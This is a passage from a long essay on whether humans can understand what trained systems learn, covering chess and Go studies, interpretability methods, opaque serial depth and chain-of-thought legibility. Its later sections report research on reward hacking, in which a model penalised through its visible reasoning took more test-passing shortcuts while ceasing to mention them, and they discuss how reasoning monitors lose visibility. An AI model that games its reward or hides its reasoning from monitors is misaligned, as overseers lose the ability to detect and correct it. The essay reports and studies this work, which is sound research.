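Teaching failed for another concept, which involves valuing space above material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of its puzzles before any teaching. In phase 3, the same player rejected AlphaZero's pawn advance because Black could try to hold on to extra material. AlphaZero had judged that doing so would leave Black's rook badly placed. The player knew about material, space and misplaced rooks, but weighed them differently from AlphaZero. If that's typical, much of what AlphaZero has and people lack may be a better sense of which familiar idea matters most in a given position, which a list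 of new concepts wouldn't capture.

### What Go professionals learned

Schut and colleagues worked only with chess, and nobody seems to have tried their method on Go, although KataGo's weights and search are public. But Go players have studied with programs like KataGo for years, and their games are recorded.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used KataGo to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For the first 60 moves of each game, they compared the chance of winning after the player's move with the chance after KataGo's choice. The quality of play was fairly flat for 66 years, then rose clearly after 2016 and 2017.

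After AlphaGo, players also began departing from previously recorded games at an earlier move. For each game, the team identified the first move that made the sequence different from every earlier game on record. Before AlphaGo, these new moves were 0.61 points worse than other moves on the study's quality scale. Afterward, the gap was 0.09, because the new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60.

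KataGo scores the play here, and many players also learn from it. A player who picked up its habits would score better even where those habits didn't improve their play. KataGo is so much stronger than people that this probably doesn't change the overall conclusion, but the scores can't distinguish understanding from imitation.

Shin and colleagues tested whether the improvement came from the simplest form of imitation, memorising the program's moves. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's first choice, but the improvement remained when the team excluded them. Move quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games already differ from every earlier game by move 21. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would no longer apply.

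These tests rule out pure memorisation of whole games but are less convincing about shorter sequences. Much early play in Go consists of local sequences in the corners, and a player can repeat a memorised one on a board that has never occurred before. A move that isn't KataGo's first choice may also be its second, so it could still be copied. Two studies give further evidence of copying. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, studied 749,190 professional moves and found the largest improvement early in the game, along with closer agreement with the program's suggestions. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise in such agreement from 2017 and suggests that people copy the machine's solutions and keep them.

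The essayist Karlsson, drawing on an earlier paper by Shin and two colleagues, notes that the improvement started about 18 months after AlphaGo's victory, around the time Leela Zero came out. Professionals could replay AlphaGo's published games long before that, but Leela Zero let them enter their own positions, try different replies and look at the search. This timing fits the idea that players need access to some of the reasoning and not just the moves. But they may also have improved because they now had an unlimited supply of answers to copy.

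Access to the open Go programs seems to have helped players improve. According to the review *Computers and chess masters*, Go players serving in the Korean army, who couldn't use the programs, didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did. This isn't a perfect comparison, since soldiers may well have less time for Go in general. The review also reports that younger players gained considerably more than older ones, and that the total improvement in Choi and colleagues' data levelled off at about two percentage points per move in less than two years.

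So professionals learned something that carries over to new positions, which is the test Kim sets for move 37. None of these studies examined how much of it they could explain. A player may have learned that a certain shape is good and where to play it, but be unable to say why except by citing the program's winning percentage.

### From chess puzzles to science

Science writer Grace Huckins reports that the grandmasters' comments suggest some explicit understanding of the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves, but that it's hard to judge how complete this understanding was. Her article, an excerpt from the book *The Prediction Revolution*, appeared in *MIT Technology Review* on 30 November 2026. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises the article.

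Puzzle scores can't show whether a player has learned the concept. A player who finds the right move in two puzzles out of four may have learned half of the concept, may have learned all of it and been unlucky, or may be using a rule of thumb that happens to work in two of the positions. The players' comments help a little, because a player who names the pawn on h6 has clearly noticed what matters in that position. But nobody can state the concept, so the comments can't be checked against it.

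Huckins also doubts that the approach would work in science, where there is no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle. Kim chose chess partly because it has clear wins and losses, ratings that show who the best players are, and a quick way to test whether someone has learned something. A physicist learning from a network trained on experimental data would often have none of these, and might have to run another experiment to find out whether the network was right.

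Scientists also need to justify what they do, and Huckins expects that they would be unhappy with methods they couldn't fully explain to their colleagues. A grandmaster, by contrast, can win with a strong move even if the reasons for it are hard to put into words. Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, thinks computers will probably soon produce solutions that physicists can't understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable, because the aim of physics is to understand everything from first principles. But he thinks new tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into pieces small enough for people to follow.

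## Can everything a Go network knows be put into words?

Go is a good place to test tools that might break a machine's solution into pieces small enough for people to follow, because the strongest open programs are free to download and their networks are much smaller than today's language models. In 2021, Daniel Filan, an AI alignment researcher, challenged his colleagues to know everything that the best Go program has learned about Go.

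### Filan's challenge

To win Filan's challenge, someone had to understand literally everything that the best public Go program knew, before a better program replaced it. The best was KataGo, but understanding a program about equally strong also counted. Filan offered a "silver medal" for understanding any program that had been the best at some point since the challenge began. Anyone who found KataGo too hard to understand could build an easier program, as long as it was also the strongest. Listing the patterns that a network detects wouldn't be enough, because a Go program also plans.

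Someone who had put everything a Go network knows into words should be able to predict, without running the network, how it would respond to an unfamiliar strategy, such as an opponent who mirrors its every move. They should also be able to write a new program that plays just like it without copying its weights. The ring attack was an unfamiliar strategy, and nobody seems to have predicted how KataGo would respond to it.

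Much of the discussion under the challenge was about the word "know". In the most demanding sense, a person knows what KataGo knows only if they hold all of it in mind and can play as well as KataGo does. A much easier standard is that they can look up any part of it and understand what they find, as with an encyclopedia. A programmer might also count as knowing it if they could rebuild the program from their own understanding, even if they played badly without a computer.

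Filan had in mind knowledge that people can state as facts, and he said that finding a satisfactory definition was part of the challenge. One commenter suggested testing whether a person can predict all of KataGo's moves, but anybody can do that by running a second copy. A person working unaided would have to predict KataGo's mistakes as well as its good moves, which is harder than playing equally well.

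Another commenter doubted that a person could share a network's knowledge at all. People can move their arms without knowing how to build one. Likewise, a lost training game may change a network only by making one weight 1% larger. A researcher could find that weight and describe the change correctly, but would still have to run the network to learn how it affects play.

### A sum with no shorter description

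The most serious objection is that the description may have to be very long. A commenter suggested that much of the program's knowledge could be a weighted sum of 20,000 board features that predicts who will win. The best weights are whichever ones predict best, so they need not follow any pattern, and there may be no description of them shorter than the full list.

A sum with five features shows the problem. The weights are invented, and a positive total favours Black.

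| Feature | Weight | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black stone on the fourth line of the left side | +0.013 | yes | no |
| White chain with three liberties near the centre | +0.021 | no | yes |
| Two black stones one point apart at the top | −0.008 | yes | no |
| White stone next to an empty corner | −0.017 | yes | yes |
| Black ko threat on the right | +0.006 | no | yes |
| **Total** | | **−0.012** | **+0.010** |

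A player can follow the complete calculation and learn almost nothing about Go. Every feature has a name and anyone can check the arithmetic, but the only explanation for why the white chain counts for 0.021 and not 0.012 is that 0.021 gave the smallest error on the training games.

With 20,000 features, it's no longer possible to pick out the important ones. Suppose 10,000 of them are present in a position, 5,050 favouring Black and 4,950 favouring White, by about 0.005 each. Black has 100 more, so the total is 100 × 0.005 = 0.5 in Black's favour, a winning chance of 75%. Ten typical reasons why Black is ahead add up to only 0.05, and someone could list ten equally good reasons why White is ahead. The piece values in chess are also weights in a sum, but there are only five of them, so a beginner can memorise them and use them in the next game.

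Chess endgame tables are a more extreme case. They list the result of perfect play for every position with up to a certain number of pieces. The program that builds a table works backwards from checkmate. It first marks every position where the player to move is checkmated as lost. It then marks a position as won if some move leads to a lost position for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a won position for the opponent. It repeats this second step until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. A person can understand the whole procedure in a few minutes and still have no idea why a particular ending takes 60 precise moves to win. The same commenter asked what it could mean to understand the table any better than that.

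Whether Go networks are like this is an open question, and the ladder experiment on Leela Zero gives evidence for both answers. A single channel carries most of the effect of a ladder breaker, so that piece of knowledge has a fairly short description. But the calculation that feeds this channel is spread over more than a hundred components, which looks more like the long sum.

### Replies to the objection

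Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that endgame tables are easy to understand in a "lazy" sense. A researcher could aim for a system that answers any question about what the program knows, or for an enormous document that people can open and read at any point. An endgame table is already such a document, since each entry records a fact like "this position is a win for White".

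That meets the challenge if "know" means being able to look things up, but each entry records a result without a reason. A third commenter wanted a procedure that explains almost any decision in terms a person can follow, with all the explanations fitting into one consistent framework. Neither an endgame table nor the sum of 20,000 features meets this standard.

The same commenter pointed out that people can know most of something without knowing its exact value. Capturing a single stone often leaves four stones in a diamond around the empty point. Players call this shape a *ponnuki* and value it highly for its influence. KataGo's network may encode that White has a ponnuki and that no nearby black group cancels its influence. A player can know this too, but to know exactly how much the shape is worth on a given board, they might have to do nearly the same calculation as the network.

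Perhaps the exact figures aren't knowledge about Go. If an equally strong program has different figures, they may be accidents of training, just as separate AlphaZero runs strongly favored different replies in the Ruy Lopez. The list of what has to be put into words could then be much shorter. It would still include some fine distinctions, because small differences in evaluation determine which moves the search examines. Evaluations of 0.10 and 0.15 both fit the description "slightly better for Black", but the choice of move may depend on the difference.

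Another participant asked whether the program's knowledge could fit into a one-year course for professionals. A teacher could leave out unimportant details and build on concepts that professionals already have, so the course could be far shorter than an explanation for a beginner. The grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero's puzzles took something like a very short version of this course. But a course would make professionals better players without teaching them everything the program knows, so it would meet a more modest goal than Filan's.

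### Do concepts become clearer as networks improve?

How long the description must be depends partly on the concepts the network uses. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder of Anthropic, expects these to change as models get stronger. He thinks very simple models are easy to interpret, while somewhat stronger ones are harder because they have only confused versions of the concepts they need. Models then become easier to interpret as their concepts become clear and familiar, and harder again beyond human ability, where their concepts are useful but increasingly alien.

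When someone asked where AlphaGo Zero would fall on this curve, Olah said he could offer only "wild speculation" without being able to examine it. He thought it must have abstractions that human players neither have nor expect. He hoped people could still understand them with effort, and he expected the effort to grow as models move further along the curve. He compared this to studying image networks, from which he had learned more than he ever needed to know about telling dog breeds apart. Nobody had told him what to look for in a dog, but he could see it once the network drew his attention to it.

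The evidence from games fits this picture only loosely. AlphaZero's late blocks contain much that researchers can't label, and the grandmasters could partly explain its moves afterwards. But a concept may also seem "alien" because nobody has found the right vocabulary yet, as with the Othello network before researchers tried labelling pieces "mine" and "theirs".

### Cammarata's case for readable networks

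Nick Cammarata made a much more optimistic case in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had studied image networks with Olah. One of the best-known puzzles from that time was a single unit that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers explained such units by superposition, the idea that a network with too few units uses the same unit for unrelated concepts. If that is right, people have to separate the concepts before they can interpret the network, usually by training a second network such as a sparse autoencoder.

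Cammarata now thinks that he and others misread this evidence. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, he found that the cat-and-car unit responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. In the last layer of the original image network, InceptionV1, almost no units were easy to interpret. When he changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, but kept the size and training data the same, 99–100% of the units in that layer became easy to interpret. He also found that units grow by branching out from one idea to related ones. In a language model, a unit that detected the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

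Cammarata counted the positive and negative activity of each unit in the language model Qwen3-32B as separate cases. In preliminary checks, about 90% of these cases had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. He warns that the exact figures depend on what counts as one job.

His evidence comes from image and language models, so it doesn't cover Go networks. Image networks learn categories that people chose, and language models learn from text that people wrote, but a self-play network has no such reason to divide its subject as people do. The Othello network, the closest comparison from a game, is less encouraging. Short rules gave good descriptions of fewer than half of the units in one layer, although a richer set of descriptions might have covered more.

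Still, his results are relevant to Olah's curve. He trained versions of the improved image network across a 300-fold range of sizes, and all were broadly readable. The small networks' concepts were coarser, such as one unit for many kinds of car, but not confused. A similar comparison is possible for Go because Leela Zero networks with 5 to 40 blocks are public.

Other researchers have found partial support in language models. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that units have short descriptions and behave predictably. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what units contribute to the output instead of what activates them. They found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. But they usually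 had to change many units to make a model get a fact wrong, which suggests that even a single fact is spread across many units.

Readable units also don't guarantee a short explanation. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many units each of 23 language models needs for each piece of text it processes to keep its predictions almost as good. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if each unit had a clear label, a complete account of one prediction would still be a very long sum.

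Critics doubt that the essay changes much. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*'s summary of *MIT Technology Review*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings.

### Training a second model to translate

If the full account is too long for people to write, a machine might write the parts they ask for. Researchers have tried this with chess commentary, using probes to extract concepts from a chess network and giving the results to a language model, which writes the comment. Suppose a move raises the probe's score for threats from 0.2 to 0.7 and hardly changes the scores for king safety and mobility. The language model would then write about the new threat and not mention the other two.

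This keeps the comment closer to the network than a language model's unaided opinion of the position would be. But the comment can only mention concepts that people labelled in advance, like the Go terms that probes found in comments. Also, a changed score doesn't show that the network chose the move for that reason.

*LatentQA* does without the fixed list of concepts by training a language model to answer open questions about another language model's activations. The training examples come from conversations with a known property, such as an instruction to talk about quantum mechanics. The answering model receives the activations and a question, and learns to give the known answer. Researchers can train it only where they already know the answers, so it has to generalise to everything else.

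In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic avoid the need for known answers by training two models together. The verbaliser receives an activation vector, the list of numbers at one layer for one piece of text, and writes a description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to produce the original numbers. Anthropic's version for general readers, *natural language autoencoders*, explains that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so the researchers can't check a description directly, but they can measure how closely the reconstruction matches the original. The score works like $r^2$ for a probe, with 1 for a perfect reconstruction.

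Both models start as copies of the language model under study. A copy that receives raw activations as input writes nonsense, so the team first trains both models on summaries of the text that produced the activations, which brings the score to 0.3–0.4. The verbaliser then generates many descriptions, and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more probable. The score would be just as good if the two models used a code that people couldn't read, so a penalty keeps the verbaliser's style close to that of the summaries. The final scores were between 0.6 and 0.8 on three Claude models.

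### How can anyone check the translation?

A high score shows that the description contains enough information to recover much of the activation, but Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that it doesn't show the description is true. For example, the verbaliser might write that an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words, in which case the claim about softening bad news could be false or missing without lowering the score.

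Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves found many false details in the descriptions. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentions. Such errors didn't become rarer with training. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than details, or when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring pieces of text. The team could establish this only for claims about the text, because there is no original against which to check claims about what the model is thinking.

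A better check is to change the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The team edited the description to be about a mouse, reconstructed both versions and added the difference to the model's activations:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\hat{h}_{\text{mouse}} - \hat{h}_{\text{rabbit}}}{\lVert \hat{h}_{\text{mouse}} - \hat{h}_{\text{rabbit}}\rVert}$$

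Here $h$ is the original activation vector, each $\hat{h}$ is a reconstruction, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. The model then ended the line with words like "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

This could have worked simply by making the word "mouse" more likely. In another test, the user asked for an odd number but the instructions revealed a reward for even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it give odd numbers more often, although the edit didn't add the word "odd". Šekrst and Geld accept that the altered activations affect the choice, but object that the activations could represent the instructions or a tendency to answer in a certain way, and needn't be the model's "belief" about the reward.

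Researchers can also test descriptions of a model's activations using facts that they know but the model doesn't state. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes such a test with English essays by writers with nine different native languages. The experimenters ask the language model Qwen3-8B for the writer's native language in 32 wordings, once with the essay and once with descriptions of the model's activations. If the descriptions reveal the language but the model doesn't name it from the essay alone, the descriptions provide information that ordinary questions miss.

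### A network that never learned language

Nobody seems to have trained a verbaliser of this kind for a Go network, and the method wouldn't transfer directly, because a copy of Leela Zero can't produce text. A separate language model would have to learn to read the activations from scratch. This may be easier than it sounds. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports that a small language model described larger models' activations better than verbalisers matched to those models did, though the larger models had also learned language. A language model has also taken KataGo's activations as input, but it predicted human moves rather than writing explanations.

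The initial training is a harder problem. A language model's activations come from text, so a summary of that text is a reasonable first description. For Go, someone would have to supply descriptions of positions, perhaps from human reviewers' comments. The verbaliser would then learn to produce descriptions like a reviewer's. If the network relied on something that players have no name for, the description might use the nearest familiar word, and it would still sound sensible.

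The round trip is also much easier to cheat in Go. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limit descriptions to fewer than 500 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models work with, and take activations from longer passages, so the verbaliser can't quote everything. A Go position with 150 stones fits in about 300 to 450 tokens as a list of coordinates. Including the last few moves, which Leela Zero also receives, would add few tokens. A reconstructor that contained a copy of the Go network could set up the position, run the network and recover every activation exactly. It would score a perfect 1 even though the description contained only the locations of the stones. A useful version would need a much tighter length limit or a ban on coordinates.

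One advantage of Go is that researchers can check edited descriptions against real boards. They could take a position with a working ladder, change "the ladder works" to "a stone breaks the ladder", and add the resulting difference to Leela Zero's activations. The probability of the ladder move should fall, as it did when Du's team patched in the breaker signal from another board. They could also compare the altered activations with those the network computes when the breaker is really on the board. Researchers usually can't make a comparable check on a language model's supposed beliefs.

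### Giving up on the complete account

The researchers best equipped to produce a complete account of a large network have turned to other work. In December 2025, Smith and seven co-authors announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to work more directly useful for AI safety. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had long aimed to break networks into understandable parts and explain how they interact, but over the past year it had shifted towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

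Lindsey is concerned that people will catch fewer problems by reading what models write, because newer models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. This makes it more urgent to develop monitors that inspect the activations directly. A monitor can be useful if it catches a few important problems and a person investigates each alarm. Filan's challenge requires accounting for everything a program knows, so progress on monitors could continue for years without getting much closer to meeting it.

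## Does reasoning in words make a trained system readable?

Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so a person can read their intermediate reasoning without a probe. AlphaGo produces no such text. The text's usefulness depends on whether the model has to write out the important steps to reach its answer, and on whether the words keep their ordinary meaning during training.

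### Rewarded for results, but starting from human text

Developers train reasoning models in much the same way as DeepMind improved AlphaGo's policy network through self-play. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer to, say, a mathematics problem, and a program checks the answer. In its simplest form, the update is

$$\Delta\theta \propto r \sum_t \frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})}{\partial \theta}$$

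Here $x$ is the problem, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the model's text, $y_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The reward $r$ might be +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The update rule is the same as AlphaGo's, with tokens in place of moves and a right answer in place of a win. It makes every token in a successful text more probable, including tokens that contributed nothing, just as AlphaGo's training reinforced the winner's bad moves too.

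AlphaGo Zero began with random weights, and nothing in its training connected its activations to words. A language model first learns to predict enormous amounts of human text, so its words start out with roughly the meanings people give them. The 2016 AlphaGo was in between, because its policy network first learned to imitate human moves, but not the reasons for them. Training the network to win then moved it away from human habits.

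### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

A transformer produces one token at a time, and for each token, information moves through the layers in one direction. Later tokens can use the activations of earlier ones, but only at the same layer or a higher one. To send a result from the last layer back to the first, the model has to write a token and read it back in. If a problem takes 200 steps that each depend on the one before, a 50-layer model that can do one step per layer would have to write down an intermediate result at least three times.

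Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this argument, which they take from Korbak, Balesni and colleagues' *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), into a number. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a system can do without passing through something a person can read. Counting layers would be too crude, because layers differ in how much they do. Instead, the three researchers break the network down into a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and count the operations on the longest path from input to output:

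$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\; \max_{P \text{ in } C}\; \text{Length}(P)$$

$C$ ranges over circuits that compute the same function as the network $f_\theta$, and $P$ over the paths through a circuit. The circuits can't be vastly larger than the network, because otherwise a table listing the answer to every possible input would count as very shallow. Nobody can check every circuit, so the published figures are upper bounds based on the network's own layout.

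Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. To add eight numbers, a circuit can add them in pairs to get four sums, then two, then one, which takes three rounds. Adding $n$ numbers this way takes $\log_2 n$ rounds, rounded up.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer takes 2 operations in sequence, a multiplication and the step that replaces negative totals with zero. The second takes 4 because each unit also has to add four products, which takes two rounds of addition. The output takes 3, a multiplication and two rounds of addition. The depth is therefore at most 9.

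For a language model, they treat the tokens as readable and measure only the stretches of computation between them. The table shows their bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the text.

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | At the maximum text length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | $4{,}370 + 8 \log_2 T$ | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | $6{,}036 + 10 \log_2 T$ | 6,206 |
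| Gemma 3 12B | $8{,}482 + 16 \log_2 T$ | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | $11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T$ | 11,662 |

Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to the bound for the largest model. In a network that also passes activations from each token to the next, the depth can grow in proportion to that length.

### What counts as readable?

The result depends heavily on which points in the computation count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether a point is readable. One is to test whether people can use the information at that point to answer questions about the model's reasoning. The other is to check what training rewarded there. If training mostly rewarded imitating human text or looking good to human readers, the information should be understandable.

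Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turn a fairly permissive version of the second approach into a precise rule. They work at Redwood Research, the safety organisation where Du studied Leela Zero. Under their rule, a model's tokens count as readable if the model first learned them from material people can understand, and if nobody has since added tokens without such a meaning or changed the model to treat its tokens as another kind of data. For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives the approximate depth as

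$$L \times \left(4\lceil \log_2 D \rceil + \lceil \log_2 T \rceil + 17\right)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ is the number of activations per token in each layer, and the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 60 layers, 8,192 activations per token and texts of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000, and the Redwood researchers would be surprised if a closed one had more than twice that.

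A developer can calculate this figure before training starts. But it is only a limit on how much reasoning can happen between tokens and doesn't show what the tokens mean, so the rule counts a chain of thought as readable even if later training turns it into gibberish.

### AlphaGo Zero by the same count

Neither group applied the measure to a Go program, so this estimate is only an illustration. The largest Leela Zero network, which is the same size as AlphaGo Zero's, has 40 residual blocks with two layers of 3×3 filters each. Each unit sums 9 × 256 = 2,304 products, which takes 12 rounds of adding in pairs. Multiplying beforehand and setting negative totals to zero afterward bring a layer to 14 sequential steps. A block takes 29, because it also adds its correction to the numbers it received. Forty blocks take 1,160 steps, and the first layer and the value output bring the total to about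 1,200.

That is roughly a quarter of the bound for the smallest Gemma 3 model, yet nobody can explain why such a network values a quiet position at 0.44. Serial depth counts only steps that must happen one after another. A Leela Zero block computes 92,416 activations in parallel, which adds nothing to the count. Although a shallow network can't work through a very long plan in one pass, its judgement can depend on thousands of small considerations at once.

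After each evaluation, AlphaGo Zero's search keeps only a position, some move probabilities and a value. If these count as readable, the depth stays at about 1,200 operations. Under Redwood's rule they wouldn't, because AlphaGo Zero's outputs never came from human material. Each simulation also depends on the averages left by earlier ones, so if the program ran them one at a time, the unread path could run through all 1,600 simulations for a move. Its depth would then be 1,600 × 1,200, or about 1.9 million operations.

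The higher figure seems too harsh, since anyone can set up the positions on a board and see which continuations the program examined, but the lower one seems too generous, because a value of 0.44 gives a verdict without a reason. A sentence in a chain of thought, such as "this fails because the ladder is broken", can give both the verdict and the reason.

### Will reward pull the text away from language?

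The update rule rewards a text for leading to the right answer, so a private abbreviation that does this gets the same reward as a clear sentence, and more if the developer also penalises long texts. The model's early training on human language pushes it towards readable text, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that this influence could weaken if developers scale up reasoning training a great deal. So far, they write, reasoning training has shaped the chain of thought less than the earlier training has. AlphaGo Zero learned from reward alone and never had a vocabulary that people could read, so we can't use it to predict how quickly a language model would drift away from one.

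Some models' reasoning has drifted noticeably from ordinary language. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, wrote strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" in its reasoning, and in some tests it used the word "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as ordinary web text does. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reward without first showing it examples of readable reasoning. Its reasoning was hard enough to follow that DeepSeek added such examples when it trained the successor, R1. The testing organisation Apollo Research found that 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for the earlier GPT-5.

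But strange text can have an ordinary meaning. Apollo found that the foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning often made sense as substitutes for English words, so a reader could translate them. Other passages resemble the shorthand in people's private notes. The model may have learned to abbreviate from human writing, so its shorthand isn't necessarily the most efficient code.

Pure repetition is even less likely to be a new language, because repeating one phrase is a very inefficient way to store information. Useless words can survive training because the update rule rewards the whole text when the answer is right. The worst repetition in o3 also seems to have come mainly from the final safety training, which came after the training on hard problems.

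This doesn't resolve the worry, because earlier versions of o3 already used familiar words in new senses before the safety training. A reader notices nonsense immediately but may miss a change in a familiar word's meaning.

Several models more capable than o3 write much closer to ordinary English, so strangeness doesn't simply increase with ability. This evidence would be easier to interpret if developers disclosed how they trained the reasoning text. The text may be clear because the model kept the style it learned from human writing, or because the developer trained it to write clearly. Training on the reasoning text can also make it a worse guide to what the model is doing.

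### A penalty that reached the reasoning

A chain of thought is legible if a person can follow it, and faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. A legible chain of thought can still be unfaithful, for example if it leaves out the most important step.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case in which Google accidentally also applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting the reward without doing the task properly, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The evidence comes from a small training run that was not part of any production model.

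During training with a penalty that had access to the model's reasoning, words related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, so the penalty probably caused the change.

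The 61% fall is in wording and is easy to misread as a fall in shortcuts. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure, for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone who looked only at the vocabulary would have thought the problem was more than half solved when it was getting worse.

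Dragan and Popa give this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. OpenAI has tried to follow the same rule since its first reasoning model. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), its chief scientist explains that if training rewards only the outcome and nobody supervises the reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to leave anything out of the text. OpenAI hid the first model's chain of thought from users partly so that it would never have to make the text presentable.

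Training may make a model's reasoning less informative even when it penalises only the final answer. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports experiments in toy settings where researchers penalised a model for mentioning in its answer that it had cheated in a certain way. The admission disappeared from its reasoning too, although the penalty didn't apply there. These are early results, and a large model may behave differently, but they matter because every developer trains the final answers.

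AlphaGo's search record can't become unfaithful in this way, because the program chooses its move from the visit counts even if training badly distorts the networks. Graepel complains that language models explain themselves after the fact, which is fair to the extent that their answers don't depend on the written reasoning the way AlphaGo's moves depend on the visit counts.

### Reasoning in activations

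Some researchers want language models to do more of their reasoning in neuralese, an informal name for reasoning that a model passes from step to step as activations instead of words. This appeals to developers because activations can hold much more information than a token. Choosing one token out of 131,072 conveys 17 bits, while a list of 4,096 activations with 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits.

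In COCONUT, which Meta researchers introduced in 2024, the model feeds the activations from the end of one step directly into the next, without choosing a token. The opaque serial depth is then the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of these steps. A model with a depth of 5,000 per pass that took 1,000 of these steps would reach 5 million, about 300 times the depth of the deepest open model that reasons in text.

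A looped transformer is a milder version. It still writes each token as usual, but first runs the same group of layers several times. Kahn (2026) reports in *Fortune* that looped models can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. The experimental model Huginn can run its loop 64 times per token, while the larger models that followed have used only two to four passes.

At least one leading model, OpenAI's Astra, appears to use loops, a design also called recurrent depth. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported this on 1 September 2026. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited its use to keep the reasoning legible. According to 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应*, Pachocki said that the computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is at most twice as deep as in GPT-4. Astra still writes a chain of thought,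 and no developer seems to have announced a frontier model that replaces its chain of thought with activations.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, thinks people have read too much into the loops. He argues that reusing layers adds computation before each token, as ordinary layers do, and doesn't suppress the written reasoning. A larger model would have the same effect. Redwood's measure supports him, since running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as running 120 layers once. But open models have deepened so slowly that Redwood estimates even doubling their depth with loops would equal years of normal growth. Adding loops is also much easier than training a deeper network. Kahn found that several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

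Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, where OpenAI acknowledges a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. OpenAI adds that the evidence comes largely from adversarial tests, and that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear but thinks a deeper architecture could be a significant part of it.

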